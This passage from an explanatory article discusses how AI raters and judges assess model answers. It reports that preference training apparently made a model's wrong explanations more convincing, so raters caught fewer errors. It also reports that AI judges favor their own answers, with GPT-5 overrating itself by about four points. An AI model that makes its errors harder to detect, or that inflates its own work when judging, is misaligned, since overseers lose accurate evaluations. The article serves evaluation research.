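Zhu and colleagues used AI raters for the larger experiments. They followed the small model Tulu 3.1 through its training on grade-school math problems. Before preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer that raters prefer, the explanation let the raters catch 71.7% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. After preference training, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made the wrong explanations more fluent and so more convincing. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to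 have some of the lowest scores.

Selection could explain part of this, because a more accurate model fails mostly on harder problems, where errors are harder to spot regardless of which model makes them. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models failed, just as quality can be compared on problems that both solved.

Adding new information to the explanations made errors easier to catch, but rewriting them in a different style didn't. For math problems, Zhu and colleagues had the model compare its answer with its other attempts and mention any inconsistencies, which gave raters something to check.

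### Essays, advice and other open tasks

Comparing only correct answers requires a way to decide which answers are correct. Two essays can defend opposite sides of a question equally well, and good advice about whether to accept a job depends on the person who asks. This method can't be used for such tasks without changes.

Parts of an open-ended task may still have right answers. A benchmark for essays could require that quotations are real and factual claims are true, and then compare style and argument only among essays that meet those conditions. This keeps an essay with invented evidence from winning because it is well written. But a strict rule would also exclude an excellent essay for one wrong date, so the rule would have to specify which errors are serious enough to disqualify an essay.

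HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbots, has 5,000 test cases and 48,562 criteria, which range from medical accuracy to tone. Each criterion has a weight, and some deduct points. With a weighted total, an answer could make up for a dangerous omission by doing well on many minor criteria. A minimum requirement for safety would prevent this.

However, the criteria that most deserve to be requirements aren't always the easiest to judge. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. A safety requirement should cover whether to send someone to an emergency room. The researchers had no settled answers to compare against, so they used the majority verdict of five AI judges as their reference. By that standard, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four points, and self-preference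 shifted some models' scores by up to ten points.

They also found that disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a criterion is vulnerable to self-preference. A benchmark could therefore require only the criteria on which different judges usually agree, and have people judge the disputed criteria that matter for safety.

Some tasks, such as writing a poem about autumn, have no correct answer, so a correctness filter can't remove bad responses before judges compare quality. Length, confident language or resemblance to the judges' own writing can still sway their verdicts, and the only protection is to test those verdicts against the judgments of the intended readers.
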